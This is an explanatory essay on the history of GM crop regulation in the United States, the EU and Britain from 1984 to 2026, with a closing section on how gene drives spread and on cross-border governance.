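In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group to decide whether existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were adequate for organisms altered with recombinant DNA. The group concluded that they mostly were. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gives practical reasons for not seeking a new statute. Agencies could apply the existing laws immediately, and no single law would easily cover products as different as vaccines, crops and pesticides.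 The group also wanted to "avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1986) announced the policy with a forecast that biotechnology would become a major industrial force.

Three US agencies did most of the regulating, and a product's use determined which agency handled it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for most food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and many microbes, and the Department of Agriculture for plants, animals and their pests. A maize plant with a built-in insecticide could fall under all three.

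This system was only partly product-based, although it is usually described that way. The Department of Agriculture required permits for engineered organisms that contained genetic material from a plant pest, but not for conventionally bred plants with the same trait. Most early GM crops contained such material because scientists often used a tumour-causing soil bacterium to carry new genes into plants. But the department could ease its own rules, and in 1993 it began allowing many field trials after a simple notification.

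The FDA came closer to ignoring how a plant was bred. Under its *Statement of Policy* (1992), a food's legal status depends on its "objective characteristics" and intended use. The FDA pointed out that conventional crops carry risks too. Cassava, for example, can release enough cyanide to kill if it is badly prepared. The FDA expected most inserted genes to add only proteins, fats or carbohydrates much like those people already eat. A company needed formal approval if an added substance was different enough to raise a safety question. Otherwise the company was responsible for the food's safety, and the FDA could act against the food once it was on sale. The FDA did not require a special label.

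Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* describes the policy as a presumption that GM foods are safe, with no duty to submit them for review. Companies could consult the FDA voluntarily before selling a new food, and they still can, according to the FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*. The FDA reported that some food biotechnology companies had wanted "strong but appropriate oversight" so that the public would trust their products. Biogen had wanted much the same from the Cambridge city council.

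### How the environment department got the job in Brussels

The European Community had twelve members in 1986, and its executive, the European Commission, drafted its laws. Until the mid-1980s, the Commission's research and industry departments handled biotechnology. The Community's only formal measure on recombinant DNA was a 1982 recommendation that member states register laboratory work.

The environment department was a surprising choice to take over. It had gained full status only in 1981 and had no permanent biotechnology specialists, and nobody had reported any environmental harm from the technology. Kritikos (2007), in *Institutions and Science in the Authorization of GMO Releases in the European Union*, uses Commission records and interviews with officials to reconstruct how the department won the job. Some in the rival departments still called the choice an "organisational paradox".

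Companies and researchers wanted to take altered organisms outdoors, where they might reproduce and spread. In November 1984 the European Commission's environment department argued in a report that existing laws did not deal adequately with such releases, and said it was considering a directive. The department also ran the Community's chemicals law, which required companies to notify the authorities about new substances, and its officials used that law as a model for regulating GM organisms.

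The industry department had reasons to cooperate. Denmark's 1986 law required a licence for each release, and the German parliament had set up an inquiry into the risks. Companies faced differing national rules just as the Community was trying to complete a single market by 1992, so a common law, even a fairly strict one, looked better. The research department preferred to keep the existing measures. A 1986 report by the OECD, a group of rich countries, gave it some support by finding "no scientific basis for specific legislation". But the OECD also recommended reviewing releases case by case, and the environment department based its proposal on that recommendation.

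Green politics helped too. Voters elected eleven Green members to the European Parliament in 1984, and the Parliament later demanded a ban on releases until binding safety rules existed. One research official told Kritikos that the environment department had "tapped cleverly" into anti-Americanism, dislike of multinationals, farm protectionism and the rising Green movements. The official came from the department that lost the argument and was speaking about twenty years later, so the remark should be treated with some caution.

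The Commission sent its proposal to the member states in May 1988, and they adopted it in April 1990 without major changes.

### A law triggered by the method

The Council of the European Communities adopted two directives on the same day. *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990) dealt with genetically modified microbes in laboratories and factories. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) covered releases of any GM organism, from small field trials to the sale of seed. The second directive defined a GM organism as one whose genes had been changed in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. It excluded some older techniques with a long safety record, including the use of mutagens.

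To sell a GM crop, a company applied to one member state, which had 90 days to assess the application. If that country was in favour, the others had 60 days to object. If national authorities could not settle an objection, the member states voted in Brussels. If they failed to agree, the Commission could approve the crop itself. Farmers throughout the Community could grow an approved crop. A government could restrict it only provisionally, under a safeguard clause that required evidence of a risk to health or the environment.

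On paper, this left governments little room to be strict. *Biosafety worldwide*, a history from the Belgian biosafety service (biosafety.be), explains that the release directive rested on the Community's power to harmonise trade rules. The directive on microbes rested on the Community's environmental powers, which allowed member states to set stricter rules, so governments had more freedom to restrict work with microbes in factories than the planting of GM crops.

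There was some public opposition before 1990, mainly from the German Greens and environmental groups, and a few cautious field tests in 1986 set off protests in France and Germany. In *European Responses to Biotechnology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2001), the Commission officials Mark Cantley and Patrice Laget recall that many Europeans thought public concern made special legislation necessary, and that separate national laws were also on the way. Concern in a few countries therefore helped to produce the 1990 directives, but it came more from activists and some parliaments than from shoppers, whose food did not yet contain GM crops. Labelled purée from GM tomatoes sold well when British supermarkets introduced it in 1996. Austria, later one of the most determined opponents, joined the EU only in 1995 and had no vote on the directives.

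For several years afterwards, European policy moved towards the American approach. Tiberghien and Papic note in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (2006) that EU countries supported the principle of "substantial equivalence", which implied that regulators should not be stricter with GM crops than with conventionally bred ones. In a 1993 White Paper on growth and jobs, the European Commission called for a review of the biotechnology laws so that they would not hold back investment. That effort led to the Commission's *Report on the Review of Directive 90/220/EEC*, dated 10 December 1996. By then, American GM soybeans had begun arriving in European ports.

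### From the first soybeans to the halt, 1996 to 1999

The soybeans were grown from Monsanto seed to tolerate the company's weedkiller, and the EU had approved them earlier that year without requiring a label. Traders mixed them with ordinary soybeans, and so many processed foods contained soya that shoppers could hardly avoid them. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. Greenpeace sent rubber dinghies to delay the ships, and the French newspaper *Libération* ran the headline "Alerte au Soja Fou", or "mad soya alert".

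Campaigners also made a more serious comparison with the beef crisis. Cattle had caught the disease from feed that contained animal remains. Feeding them this way was cheap, and official experts had judged it safe on the assumption that the industry would follow the guidelines. Levidow (2009), in *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech*, describes how campaigners presented GM crops as a repeat of this mistake, in which experts approved an efficient kind of farming and played down what they did not know. Levidow plainly sympathises with the critics. Nobody had shown that the soybeans were harmful, but the argument did not depend on that, because it was about whether officials deserved trust.

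The Commission then made things worse in December 1996 by deciding to approve Bt 176, an insect-resistant maize that also carried an antibiotic-resistance gene. Ciba-Geigy, soon to become part of Novartis, had developed the maize. France had handled the application and, by Levidow's account, was the only member state in favour. The Commission issued the formal decision in January 1997, and the European Parliament condemned it that April.

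Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the maize. The EU's scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but, as Tiberghien and Papic recount, the other governments refused to vote on lifting them. In September 1997 the Commission demanded that all three countries drop their bans, but it lacked the political authority to take them to court.

Countries' objections had little in common. Levidow reports that Danish officials worried about weedkiller in groundwater, while Austria was promoting organic farming as a way for small farms to survive. The Italian parliament wanted to protect regional foods, and British conservation advisers feared for wildlife in and around fields. All of them could present these worries as risks under Directive 90/220, because the directive didn't define exactly what counted as harm. Campaigners used "contamination" to describe drifting pollen,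 corporate money in science, the influence of multinationals on democracy and much else. This usage comes close to stigma in the strict sense, because campaigners were condemning the whole technology, whatever the crop.

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. They carried a gene for a protein that scientists believed harmless to mammals, so Pusztai suspected that the process of genetic modification had changed the potato in some unknown way. If he was right, the safety of every GM food was in doubt. The institute suspended him and he lost his post. His supporters believed it was suppressing an unwelcome result, and in February 1999 the case became front-page news. In June the Royal Society, Britain's science academy,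 reviewed the experiments and judged them too flawed to support any conclusion. By then most of the big British supermarkets had decided against GM ingredients.

Supermarkets had particular reasons to drop GM ingredients. They had built up their own-brand foods as a mark of quality, so doubts about an ingredient reflected on the shop. A 1997 law required labels on new GM foods but did not settle how to test for GM material, and shops competed to call their food "non-GM" by different definitions. By 1999, according to Levidow, European chains had removed GM grain from their own brands to avoid labelling it. Food companies changed suppliers across the continent, including in countries where customers had complained much less. Animal feed was the exception, and European farmers went on feeding GM soya to their livestock.

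The EU granted 18 authorisations under the 1990 directive, but none after October 1998. On 25 June 1999 the environment ministers of France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Their declaration had no legal force, but the five countries held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent a majority. The Commission could still have approved crops without a majority, as it had approved the maize, but it stopped doing so.

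### France changes sides

France and Britain had led the effort to get GM crops approved across the EU, so early attitudes do not easily explain France's part in the halt. The reversal took about three years. In 1996 the campaign group Ecoropa got several hundred scientists to sign a petition for a moratorium, though many of them wanted tighter regulation rather than a ban. Early in 1997 the government refused to let French farmers grow the maize it had just helped get approved in Brussels. A new left-wing government, with the Green politician Dominique Voynet as environment minister, allowed cultivation that November. Ecoropa and Greenpeace challenged the decision in France's highest administrative court. The court gave them some support in an interim ruling in September 1998 but not in its final ruling.

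The next crop was oilseed rape, which crosses easily with related weeds. The French government's expert advisers expected weeds to eventually become resistant to the weedkillers that the GM variety tolerated. In early 1998 INRA, the state institute for farm research, left a joint project on the crop with seed companies, partly to protect its reputation for neutral research on risk. In March the developer, AgrEvo, destroyed its own French field trials to avoid more bad publicity. In November the government announced that it would not approve the crop, although France had sponsored it in the EU procedure.

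The main French farmers' union, the FNSEA, wanted GM maize so that its members could compete and use less pesticide. The smaller Confédération Paysanne said that GM seed would make farmers dependent on multinational companies. Its argument was less about food safety than about who should control farming. The union's spokesman, José Bové, became famous in August 1999 for helping to dismantle a half-built McDonald's.

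Between 1995 and 1999, the publicity about GM crops, the parties in the French government and the market for GM grain all changed. French attitudes to food and the countryside presumably stayed much the same, and the 1990 directive did not change. A culture that was always hostile would explain why campaigners found an audience, but not why the government championed these crops at first.

The political scientist Falkner (2007) finds a similar reversal in the EU's foreign policy. In the early 1990s, European governments showed little enthusiasm for a binding treaty on GM organisms. By January 2000, when countries agreed the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the EU was the main supporter among rich countries of a rule that lets a country refuse imports of living GM organisms as a precaution when the science is uncertain. Falkner attributes the change mainly to shifts in the domestic economics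 and politics of GM crops. He objects that scholars who explain such positions by distinctive European values ignore the earlier record and the conflicts inside Europe.

The supermarkets' behaviour suggests how that could have worked. Once European food companies had stopped buying GM grain, strict import rules cost them little. But they had stopped for fear of losing customers, so their economic interest was partly a result of stigma. Falkner's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that Europe's values on GM crops were settled from the beginning than against the idea that stigma mattered.

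### Why the American scares faded

American campaigners arguably had better material. In May 1999 the entomologist John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that 44% of monarch caterpillars died within four days when fed milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant maize, while none died on leaves with ordinary pollen. Within days the European Commission put a pending application for another insect-resistant maize on hold. The EPA left its approvals in place and asked companies for more data, and researchers measured how much pollen caterpillars encounter in real fields. In 2001 they concluded that the risk from the most widely grown types was negligible. The exception was Bt 176, the maize that had caused so much trouble in Europe, whose pollen was far more toxic, but American farmers grew little of it and were already giving it up.

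StarLink was a clearer failure of regulation. The EPA had approved this maize in 1998 for animal feed only, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion, as many allergens do. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced it had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and the developer, Aventis, gave up its licence the next month. Government scientists tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no antibodies to the protein.

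Selling StarLink as human food was already illegal, so people could blame a company and its grain handlers for breaking the rules without deciding that the rules were wrong. In Europe the disputed soybeans and maize were legal, so the blame fell on the regulators.

American campaigners also had fewer ways to turn alarm into policy. No group of states could hold up a federal approval as five governments could in Brussels. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes American regulators of GM crops as working closely with industry and giving campaign groups little access. Jeremy Rifkin had overcome this lack of access in the ice-minus case by going to court, but a federal judge upheld the FDA's 1992 policy in the same month as the StarLink discovery.

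American agriculture also had more to lose. By 1999 farmers had planted roughly half of the country's soybean land with GM varieties. GM food carried no label, so shoppers could not easily identify it, and they had not just lived through a beef scandal. All these conditions favoured the same outcome, so we cannot tell from the American case which of them mattered most.

The scares had some effects. Gerber dropped GM ingredients from its baby food in 1999, and the EPA stopped approving GM crops for animal feed alone. In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a new GM food, but it never put the rule into force, and consultation remained voluntary.

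### New laws and the end of the halt

The Brussels review began as a search for lighter rules but led to stricter ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) kept the use of genetic modification as the trigger for regulation. Under the directive, a first approval lasts no more than ten years, companies have to monitor a crop after it goes on sale, and governments have to record where GM crops are growing. Assessors must consider indirect and delayed effects, including the changes in weedkiller use that had worried the Danes and the British. The directive also refers explicitly to the precautionary principle, the idea that officials may act against a serious possible harm before the evidence is conclusive.

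Two regulations followed in 2003. The first, on GM food and feed, made the new European Food Safety Authority responsible for scientific assessment. Under the 1997 law, highly refined oil from GM soybeans had needed no label if no altered DNA or protein remained in it. The new regulation required a label on any food made from a GM crop, even if no altered DNA or protein could be detected. Food was exempt if accidental GM material made up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient. The second regulation required each company in the supply chain to keep records on GM products and pass the information on. Animal feed was the largest European use of GM crops, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten it needed no label.

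The Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn, acting alone because ministers had again failed to reach a majority for or against. Tiberghien and Papic count nine new approvals by May 2006, but the argument was still not settled. They contrast this with Japan, which also tightened its safety and labelling rules under public pressure but had a much quieter debate after 2001 and did not disrupt trade with the United States. They blame the EU's continuing dispute on its divided institutions, which exposed every disagreement and gave small countries and campaign groups repeated chances to reopen the question. The World Trade Organization later ruled against the halt.

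### How much stigma explains

Stigma cannot have caused Europe to regulate crops by the method used to make them, or to put the environment department in charge, because both decisions date from before most Europeans had any opinion about GM food. The 1990 law also contained the objection procedure and the safeguard clause, which were meant for ordinary disagreements about risk, and opponents of GM crops used both. Governments would probably not have blocked every new crop at once, or kept bans that the EU's own scientific advisers called unjustified, if voters and shoppers had not turned against the technology.

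The effect of stigma is clearest in the supermarkets, because they dropped GM ingredients without any law requiring it. Stigma probably also caused the 1999 halt and changed the direction of the review that led to the 2001 directive. The beef crisis contributed too, as did the arrival of Green ministers, who by 2001 held five of the fifteen environment ministries.

The directive on contained microbes gives some idea of what might have happened to the crop rules with less public attention. The Commission had proposed the two laws together, and genetic modification triggered both. According to biosafety.be, officials soon recognised that the paperwork for contained work was out of proportion to the risk. They reviewed the directive with American competition in mind, and in October 1998, while supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their shelves, governments amended it to match its controls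 more closely to the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because bacteria in a sealed tank raise fewer environmental questions than maize in a field, but it suggests that a European law triggered by genetic modification was not especially hard to loosen where the public was not paying attention.

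## What happened to the GM regimes after 2004

The EU's halt on GM approvals ended in May 2004, but a legal challenge to it was still under way. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) a year earlier. In February 2006, a WTO panel found in a 1,050-page interim report that the EU had maintained an unlawful general moratorium from 1999 to 2003 (Jasanoff 2008, *Trading Uncertainties*). It also found that several member states had banned approved products without scientific evidence or a proper risk assessment. The final ruling in May 2006 confirmed both findings.

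The ruling changed little. The panel objected to the delay, which was already over, rather than to the EU's approval law. The national bans were still in force, but ministers had already voted in June 2005 to keep bans that the Commission wanted lifted, and they did so again in December 2006 and February 2007. Canada and Argentina eventually settled for regular talks with the EU, and the United States never went ahead with retaliatory tariffs.

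Governments also went on disagreeing about each new crop. National experts settle most of the EU's technical decisions in committee. The Commission counted 2,637 draft decisions of this kind in a single year, and only 11 had to go to ministers. Six of those concerned GM food or crops. When ministers could not reach a majority either, the Commission had to decide alone. *Why Science Cannot Tame Politics*, a study of this procedure, notes that the Commission invariably decided in favour of approval. This was still happening in June 2026, when the Commission approved a GM soybean after governments had again failed to agree, according to *After the NGT Regulation, Time to Rationalise the GMO Directive*, an opinion article in Seed World by a critic of the EU's rules.

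That soybean, like nearly every GM crop the EU has approved since 2004, was for import only. The only crop the EU approved for growing under the 2001 directive was Amflora, a potato designed by the German company BASF to make industrial starch. Farmers in Germany showed almost no interest in it, and BASF stopped selling it in 2012.

### National bans become easier

Under the 2001 directive, a government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to claim that it was dangerous. *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened in Germany after farmers began to grow MON810, an insect-resistant maize, in 2005. A public register listed the location of every field, and villages quarrelled over the fields. In spring 2009 the government banned the maize, citing evidence that it might harm species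 other than the pests it was meant to kill. Some scientists called that justification incomplete and confused. The likelihood of more protests had also influenced the decision, but the government could not give that as its legal reason.

EU Directive 2015/412 let member states restrict the growing of GM crops for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. Lindberg, Bain and Selfa (2023) report in *Regulating gene editing in agriculture and food in the European Union* that 18 member states had opted out by November 2020. Only Spain and Portugal were growing any GM crops.

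The law made the restrictions more durable in one respect. Opponents can use new safety studies to challenge a ban based on evidence of danger, but not one based on land use or farm policy.

### The Court of Justice and gene editing

Since 1990, the EU's GM rules had exempted mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to change a plant's genes at random. Gene editing can make similar small changes, though not at random. Groups including the Confédération Paysanne, the French farmers' union that had fought GM maize in the 1990s, argued that edited plants should not be exempt. A French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

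In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record, so edited plants fell under GM law. A company that used CRISPR to change one letter of a plant's DNA would need full authorisation, even though a breeder could alter thousands of letters with radiation without any.

This is the clearest case in the European record of an early choice determining a later one. Officials had chosen the method as the trigger for regulation more than twenty years before anyone used CRISPR on a crop, and that decided how the EU treated CRISPR. The wording still left the judges some freedom, and one of the court's own legal advisers had recommended a more lenient reading that January.

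Inspectors also could not reliably enforce the ruling. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they cannot always tell an edit from a natural mutation. In November 2019, governments asked the Commission for a study, which appeared in April 2021 and concluded that GM law was not fit for regulating many edited plants.

Lindberg and colleagues studied the debate that followed the ruling, using 27 interviews and 53 articles from the news site Euractiv. They found that both supporters and critics of gene editing warned about path dependence, in innovation and in farming, to win support for the future they wanted. Claims that European policy is "locked in" therefore need some care, since they often come from people campaigning to shape that policy.

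### England changes its law first

Britain left the EU in January 2020 and stopped following most EU rules at the end of that year. A week later, the government opened a consultation on taking some edited organisms out of GM law. Boris Johnson had promised as much in 2019, in his first speech as prime minister.

The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act became law in March 2023. It covers organisms whose genetic changes could have come about through traditional breeding or natural processes. The Act includes animals, but so far the government has brought it into force only for plants, from November 2025. Developers still need official confirmation that a plant qualifies, and food made from it needs a separate authorisation but no special label. Scotland and Wales did not adopt the new system. "Precision bred" products cannot be sold in Northern Ireland because of the post-Brexit trade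 arrangements there (UK Government, 2026).

A Conservative government passed the Act and a Labour one put it into practice, so the policy survived a change of party. England's experience also helps separate deadlock in Brussels from public distrust as explanations for Europe's strictness. England rewrote its law within about three years of leaving the EU, which suggests that membership had been holding it back. But Parliament kept the inherited EU rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, even though other governments could no longer outvote or obstruct it. Deadlock in Brussels can't explain that choice, but lasting public distrust of GM crops might, as might the wish to keep selling food to the EU.

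### The EU's 2026 regulation

The Commission proposed its own reform in July 2023. Governments were sharply divided, and the effect of patents on small plant breeders became the main point of dispute. They reached a deal with the European Parliament on 4 December 2025. Wolff reports in *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* that 18 countries with about 66% of the EU's population supported it, just above the 65% minimum.

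The last step came on 17 June 2026, when the Parliament's president declared the text approved without amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July, but according to the European Commission it will apply only from 17 July 2028, so edited plants remain under GM law until then.

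The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders have gene-edited or given genes from species they could be crossed with. It divides these plants into two categories and leaves the rules for other GM crops unchanged.

| Type of plant | What it includes | Rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
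| Category 1 | Plants with changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding | Exempt from GM law once officials confirm the category; labels on seed but not on food; banned from organic farming |
| Category 2 | All other plants covered by the regulation | GM authorisation, with testing adapted to the plant; labels and tracing; countries may ban cultivation |
| Older kind of GM crop | Plants with genes from species they cannot be crossed with | Existing GM law, including national bans |

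In Category 1, an edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or delete any number. Each protein-coding stretch of DNA may contain no more than three such edits. Breeders may also insert longer sequences that already exist in the plant or in relatives it can be crossed with, usually only if they do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. In total, a plant may have no more than 20 changes for each copy of its basic genome. The limit is therefore 40 for maize, which has two copies, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

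A plant that meets these limits still goes into category 2 if its developer intended it to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide. Nearly all GM crops grown worldwide have at least one of these traits, and much of the European argument in the 1990s was about them.

For category 1 plants, the regulation also removes the procedure that opponents had used to block crops. Officials check only whether a plant fits the definition, normally within 30 working days, and carry out no risk assessment. National authorities can object to a finding made before a field trial, but the Commission then decides. National governments can only advise it, so five of them could no longer stop these plants the way five governments stopped GM crops in 1999.

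The EU regulation still defines the plants it covers as "genetically modified", and it covers them because they were made with certain techniques. Officials look at the finished plant only after that. In the seed industry's press, AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) is therefore only half right to describe a shift from regulating the process to regulating the product. A breeder who gets the same DNA sequence with radiation instead does not have to prove anything to officials, can sell the seed without a special label and can supply organic farmers.

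The regulation's preamble states that weedkiller-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", but the extra controls apply only to crops made with the new techniques.

### American rules after 2004

The United States already had lenient rules, and its main change toward stricter ones concerned labels. After a long campaign, Vermont began to require labels on GM food in July 2016. Two weeks later Congress passed a national law to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Vermont senator Patrick Leahy complained that there had been "no committee process, no debate or amendment process".

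The Department of Agriculture issued the detailed standard in 2018, and companies had to comply from 2022. It required disclosure only when a food contained detectable altered genetic material, a condition that EU law had dropped in 2003. The department put its marketing service in charge of the standard, and that service has no part in deciding whether a crop is safe to grow. Campaigners had won a rule based on how food was produced, but it did not affect crop approvals.

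Both parties supported lenient treatment of edited crops. The Obama administration updated the Coordinated Framework in January 2017, confirming that existing agencies and laws would handle them. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies not to distinguish arbitrarily between similar products made with different technologies. The Department of Agriculture responded in 2020 with a rule that exempted plants with a single genetic change that conventional breeding could produce.

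In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule after farm and environmental groups sued. The judge found that the department had not properly justified the exemptions. The department went back to its earlier plant-pest regulations, which often do not cover edited plants. Under those regulations it had already told developers that they did not need its approval to sell a CRISPR-edited maize and a non-browning mushroom. The ruling therefore removed a formal exemption but did not necessarily bring edited plants under regulation.

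As in the ice-minus case, the opponents won by using a general law on how agencies must make decisions. The case also shows that lenient rules persist in their own way. Congress had never written a law for GM crops, so the department could loosen its rules without a vote in Congress, but a court could also restore the rules the department had first written in the 1980s.

### National styles of regulation

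Such lasting differences may come from national cultures of regulation more than from particular laws. In 1995 Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, described three such cultures in biotechnology. Americans saw the technology as a set of products and asked whether each one was physically dangerous. The British saw it as a process that deserved special attention because its effects were uncertain and partly social. Germans also worried about it as a programme in which science, industry and the state might together abuse their power.

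Jasanoff thinks these cultures reflect different "civic epistemologies", the ways citizens expect a state to produce and test the knowledge it acts on. Americans tend to fight over evidence in court, for example, while Britain has relied on trusted individuals and Germany on committees that build agreement among different interests. Jasanoff does not think these habits determine policy, and rejects "rigid path dependency" as an account of national histories.

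Ely and colleagues tested whether the three cultures had lasted. They pooled research from several earlier projects, covering 1986 to January 2021. Their material included laws, speeches, advisory committee minutes and 57 interviews with officials, experts, companies and campaigners. They looked for signs of the three cultures in each country's decisions, and for the political or legal openings that had allowed change.

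The United States changed least. Ely and colleagues found that its safety rules had focused on products for over 30 years, under six presidents, which they call a form of lock-in. They noted one departure besides labelling. From 1998, after pressure from environmental groups and a lawsuit by 73 plaintiffs, the Environmental Protection Agency required farmers who grew insect-resistant GM crops to take steps to stop pests from becoming resistant.

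Britain's approach changed more, from one closer to Germany's to one closer to America's. After the food scares of the 1990s, its government paid for large field experiments, organised a national debate called "GM Nation?" and set up a commission that considered the direction of farming as a whole. By early 2021 it was proposing to exempt gene-edited plants from GM rules because they resembled conventional ones.

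The German government repeatedly consulted the public without reaching agreement. Environmental groups walked out of one round table, and an attempt to write the 2015 opt-out into German law failed in 2017. But opinion was shifting even among the Greens, 22 of whom called in 2020 for looser rules on gene editing, arguing that the existing ones favoured monopolies. The party voted to keep strict regulation but to permit research.

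Ely and colleagues conclude that the countries have "somewhat dynamic trajectories" rather than fixed cultures. The evidence for continuity is good for the United States and fair for Germany. But Britain showed signs of all three cultures within about twenty years, while its underlying civic epistemology supposedly stayed the same. A theory that allows that much change is difficult to refute. The idea of political openings better explains the timing of these changes, and Brexit was plainly one such opening, but they are much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict.

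Events since 2021 have made national culture look less decisive. Germany must apply the 2026 regulation like every other member state and will not be able to use the GM opt-out against category 1 plants.

### Ending the lock-in or going around it

Burns (2012) argued that EU biotechnology policy was locked into a "sub-optimal path", with a fractured system and few new crops on the market. On this account, a fairly small early decision mattered more than a later outside shock. The decision that fits best is the Commission's choice in the mid-1980s to let its environment department take the lead, which produced a law triggered by genetic modification. The beef crisis of 1996 is the obvious candidate for the shock.

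The 2018 ruling, six years after Burns wrote, supports the argument because it depended on the scope of that trigger and had nothing to do with beef. But the environment department cannot have kept the policy in place, because the Commission moved responsibility for GM crops to its health department in 2010 and the law hardly changed for another 16 years. By then the definition was part of several other laws, including those on labelling and organic farming, and governments that disliked GM crops had little reason to reopen it. Whether the result was "sub-optimal" is also a matter of opinion, since many of the governments that banned cultivation would say the system had worked.

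One supporter of the 2026 regulation, quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, cited innovation, competitiveness and food security as reasons for it. The regulation's preamble adds climate change and the EU's "strategic autonomy", its ability to manage without depending on others. The preamble does not mention Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which raised fears about food supplies and may have helped the proposal. The invasion cannot have started the reform, because governments had asked for the study in 2019 and the Commission had declared the old law unsuitable in 2021.

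Pressures such as competitiveness and drought gave politicians a reason to act, but they do not explain why the EU freed edited plants and kept GM crops under the old law. American farmers have been able to buy a drought-tolerant GM maize since 2013, and a crop of that kind could serve competitiveness or food security as well as an edited one. The EU treated edited plants differently because supporters could present them as something other than GM crops. They contained no genes from unrelated species, many were indistinguishable from conventional plants, and the public had not spent thirty years hearing about them.

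The regulation therefore bypasses the lock-in more than it ends it. Political scientists call this layering, in which lawmakers keep an old rule and add a new one that removes some cases from it. According to the preamble, there is "no indication" that the rules for crops with genes from unrelated species need changing. Category 2 plants stay under those rules with some adjustments, and countries can still ban farmers from growing them. No EU institution seriously tried to repeal the 2001 directive, so nobody knows how much resistance a repeal would have met. The reformers' decision not to try suggests that they expected a lot of resistance.

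Layering can still change a system considerably if most new products go through the new layer. Seed companies now have a strong reason to design plants that fit category 1, and the Commission can revise the category's numerical limits as scientists learn more about what nature and conventional breeding can produce. Parliament or the governments could veto such a revision, but it would not require a new law. Older GM crops, by contrast, could leave the system only if the EU amended the directive itself.

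## Gene drives: a new technology under an old dispute

Unlike many gene-edited plants, a gene drive could not be mistaken for a product of conventional breeding. Its developers add new genes to a wild animal and intend them to spread on their own, much as opponents of GM crops had feared modified genes would spread through drifting pollen. The dispute over crops was well under way when biologists worked out how to build gene drives, and governments discussed the technology in treaty bodies that already dealt with GM crops.

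### How a drive spreads

An animal normally passes on each of its two copies of a gene to half of its offspring. A CRISPR gene drive includes a guide and the gene for an enzyme that cuts DNA at the site the guide specifies. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the unmodified chromosome at that site, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive from the other chromosome. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

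Suppose the copying never fails and the drive doesn't harm its carriers. A parent passes on an unmodified copy only if both of its copies are unmodified. If *q* is the share of unmodified copies and the animals mate at random, their share in the next generation is *q*². If the drive starts at 1% of copies, *q* is 99%, and repeated squaring raises the drive's share to about 2%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 27.5% over five generations. It passes 99% in the ninth generation, which could be within a year for malaria mosquitoes. An ordinary harmless gene would, on average, stay at 1%.

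Real drives are slower because copying sometimes fails and carriers are often less healthy. Let *c* be the share of attempts at copying that succeed, and *s* the share of offspring that a carrier loses. While the drive is rare, its share grows each generation by a factor of about

(1 + *c*) × (1 − *s*).

If copying works 90% of the time and carriers leave 20% fewer offspring, the drive's frequency grows by a factor of 1.9 × 0.8, or about 1.5, each generation and reaches only 8% after five generations. If the factor is below 1, the drive dies out. But a drive that copies itself perfectly can spread even if carriers leave nearly 50% fewer offspring, which is why biologists hope to use drives to shrink mosquito populations.

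Resistance can stop a drive. Cells sometimes repair the cut by joining the loose ends, which can alter the site so that the enzyme no longer cuts it. If the gene still works, animals with the altered site are immune to the drive and healthier than its carriers, so their descendants take over. This happened to an early mosquito drive in cages at Imperial College London. In 2018 the same laboratory reported a drive aimed at part of a sex-determining gene that can hardly change without making mosquitoes infertile. It reached every mosquito in two cages within 11 generations, and both populations died out. Wild populations are far larger and more varied, so resistance is more likely to appear there.

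A drive can also spread across borders. In Mali, researchers caught malaria mosquitoes in nets hung from balloons, between 40 and 290 metres up, and estimated in 2019 that the wind could carry them as far as 300 kilometres in a night. A government can turn away a shipment of GM maize, but it can't keep out mosquitoes carried by the wind. The Cartagena Protocol, the 2000 treaty on trade in GM organisms, gives a country a say before the first shipment of GM seed arrives. It mainly requires countries to warn and consult their neighbours about organisms that cross the border by themselves. One government's approval could therefore, in effect, decide for a whole region. Some researchers are designing drives that fade out after a number of generations, or spread only where carriers are already common, partly to avoid this problem.

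### The proposals and the call for a moratorium

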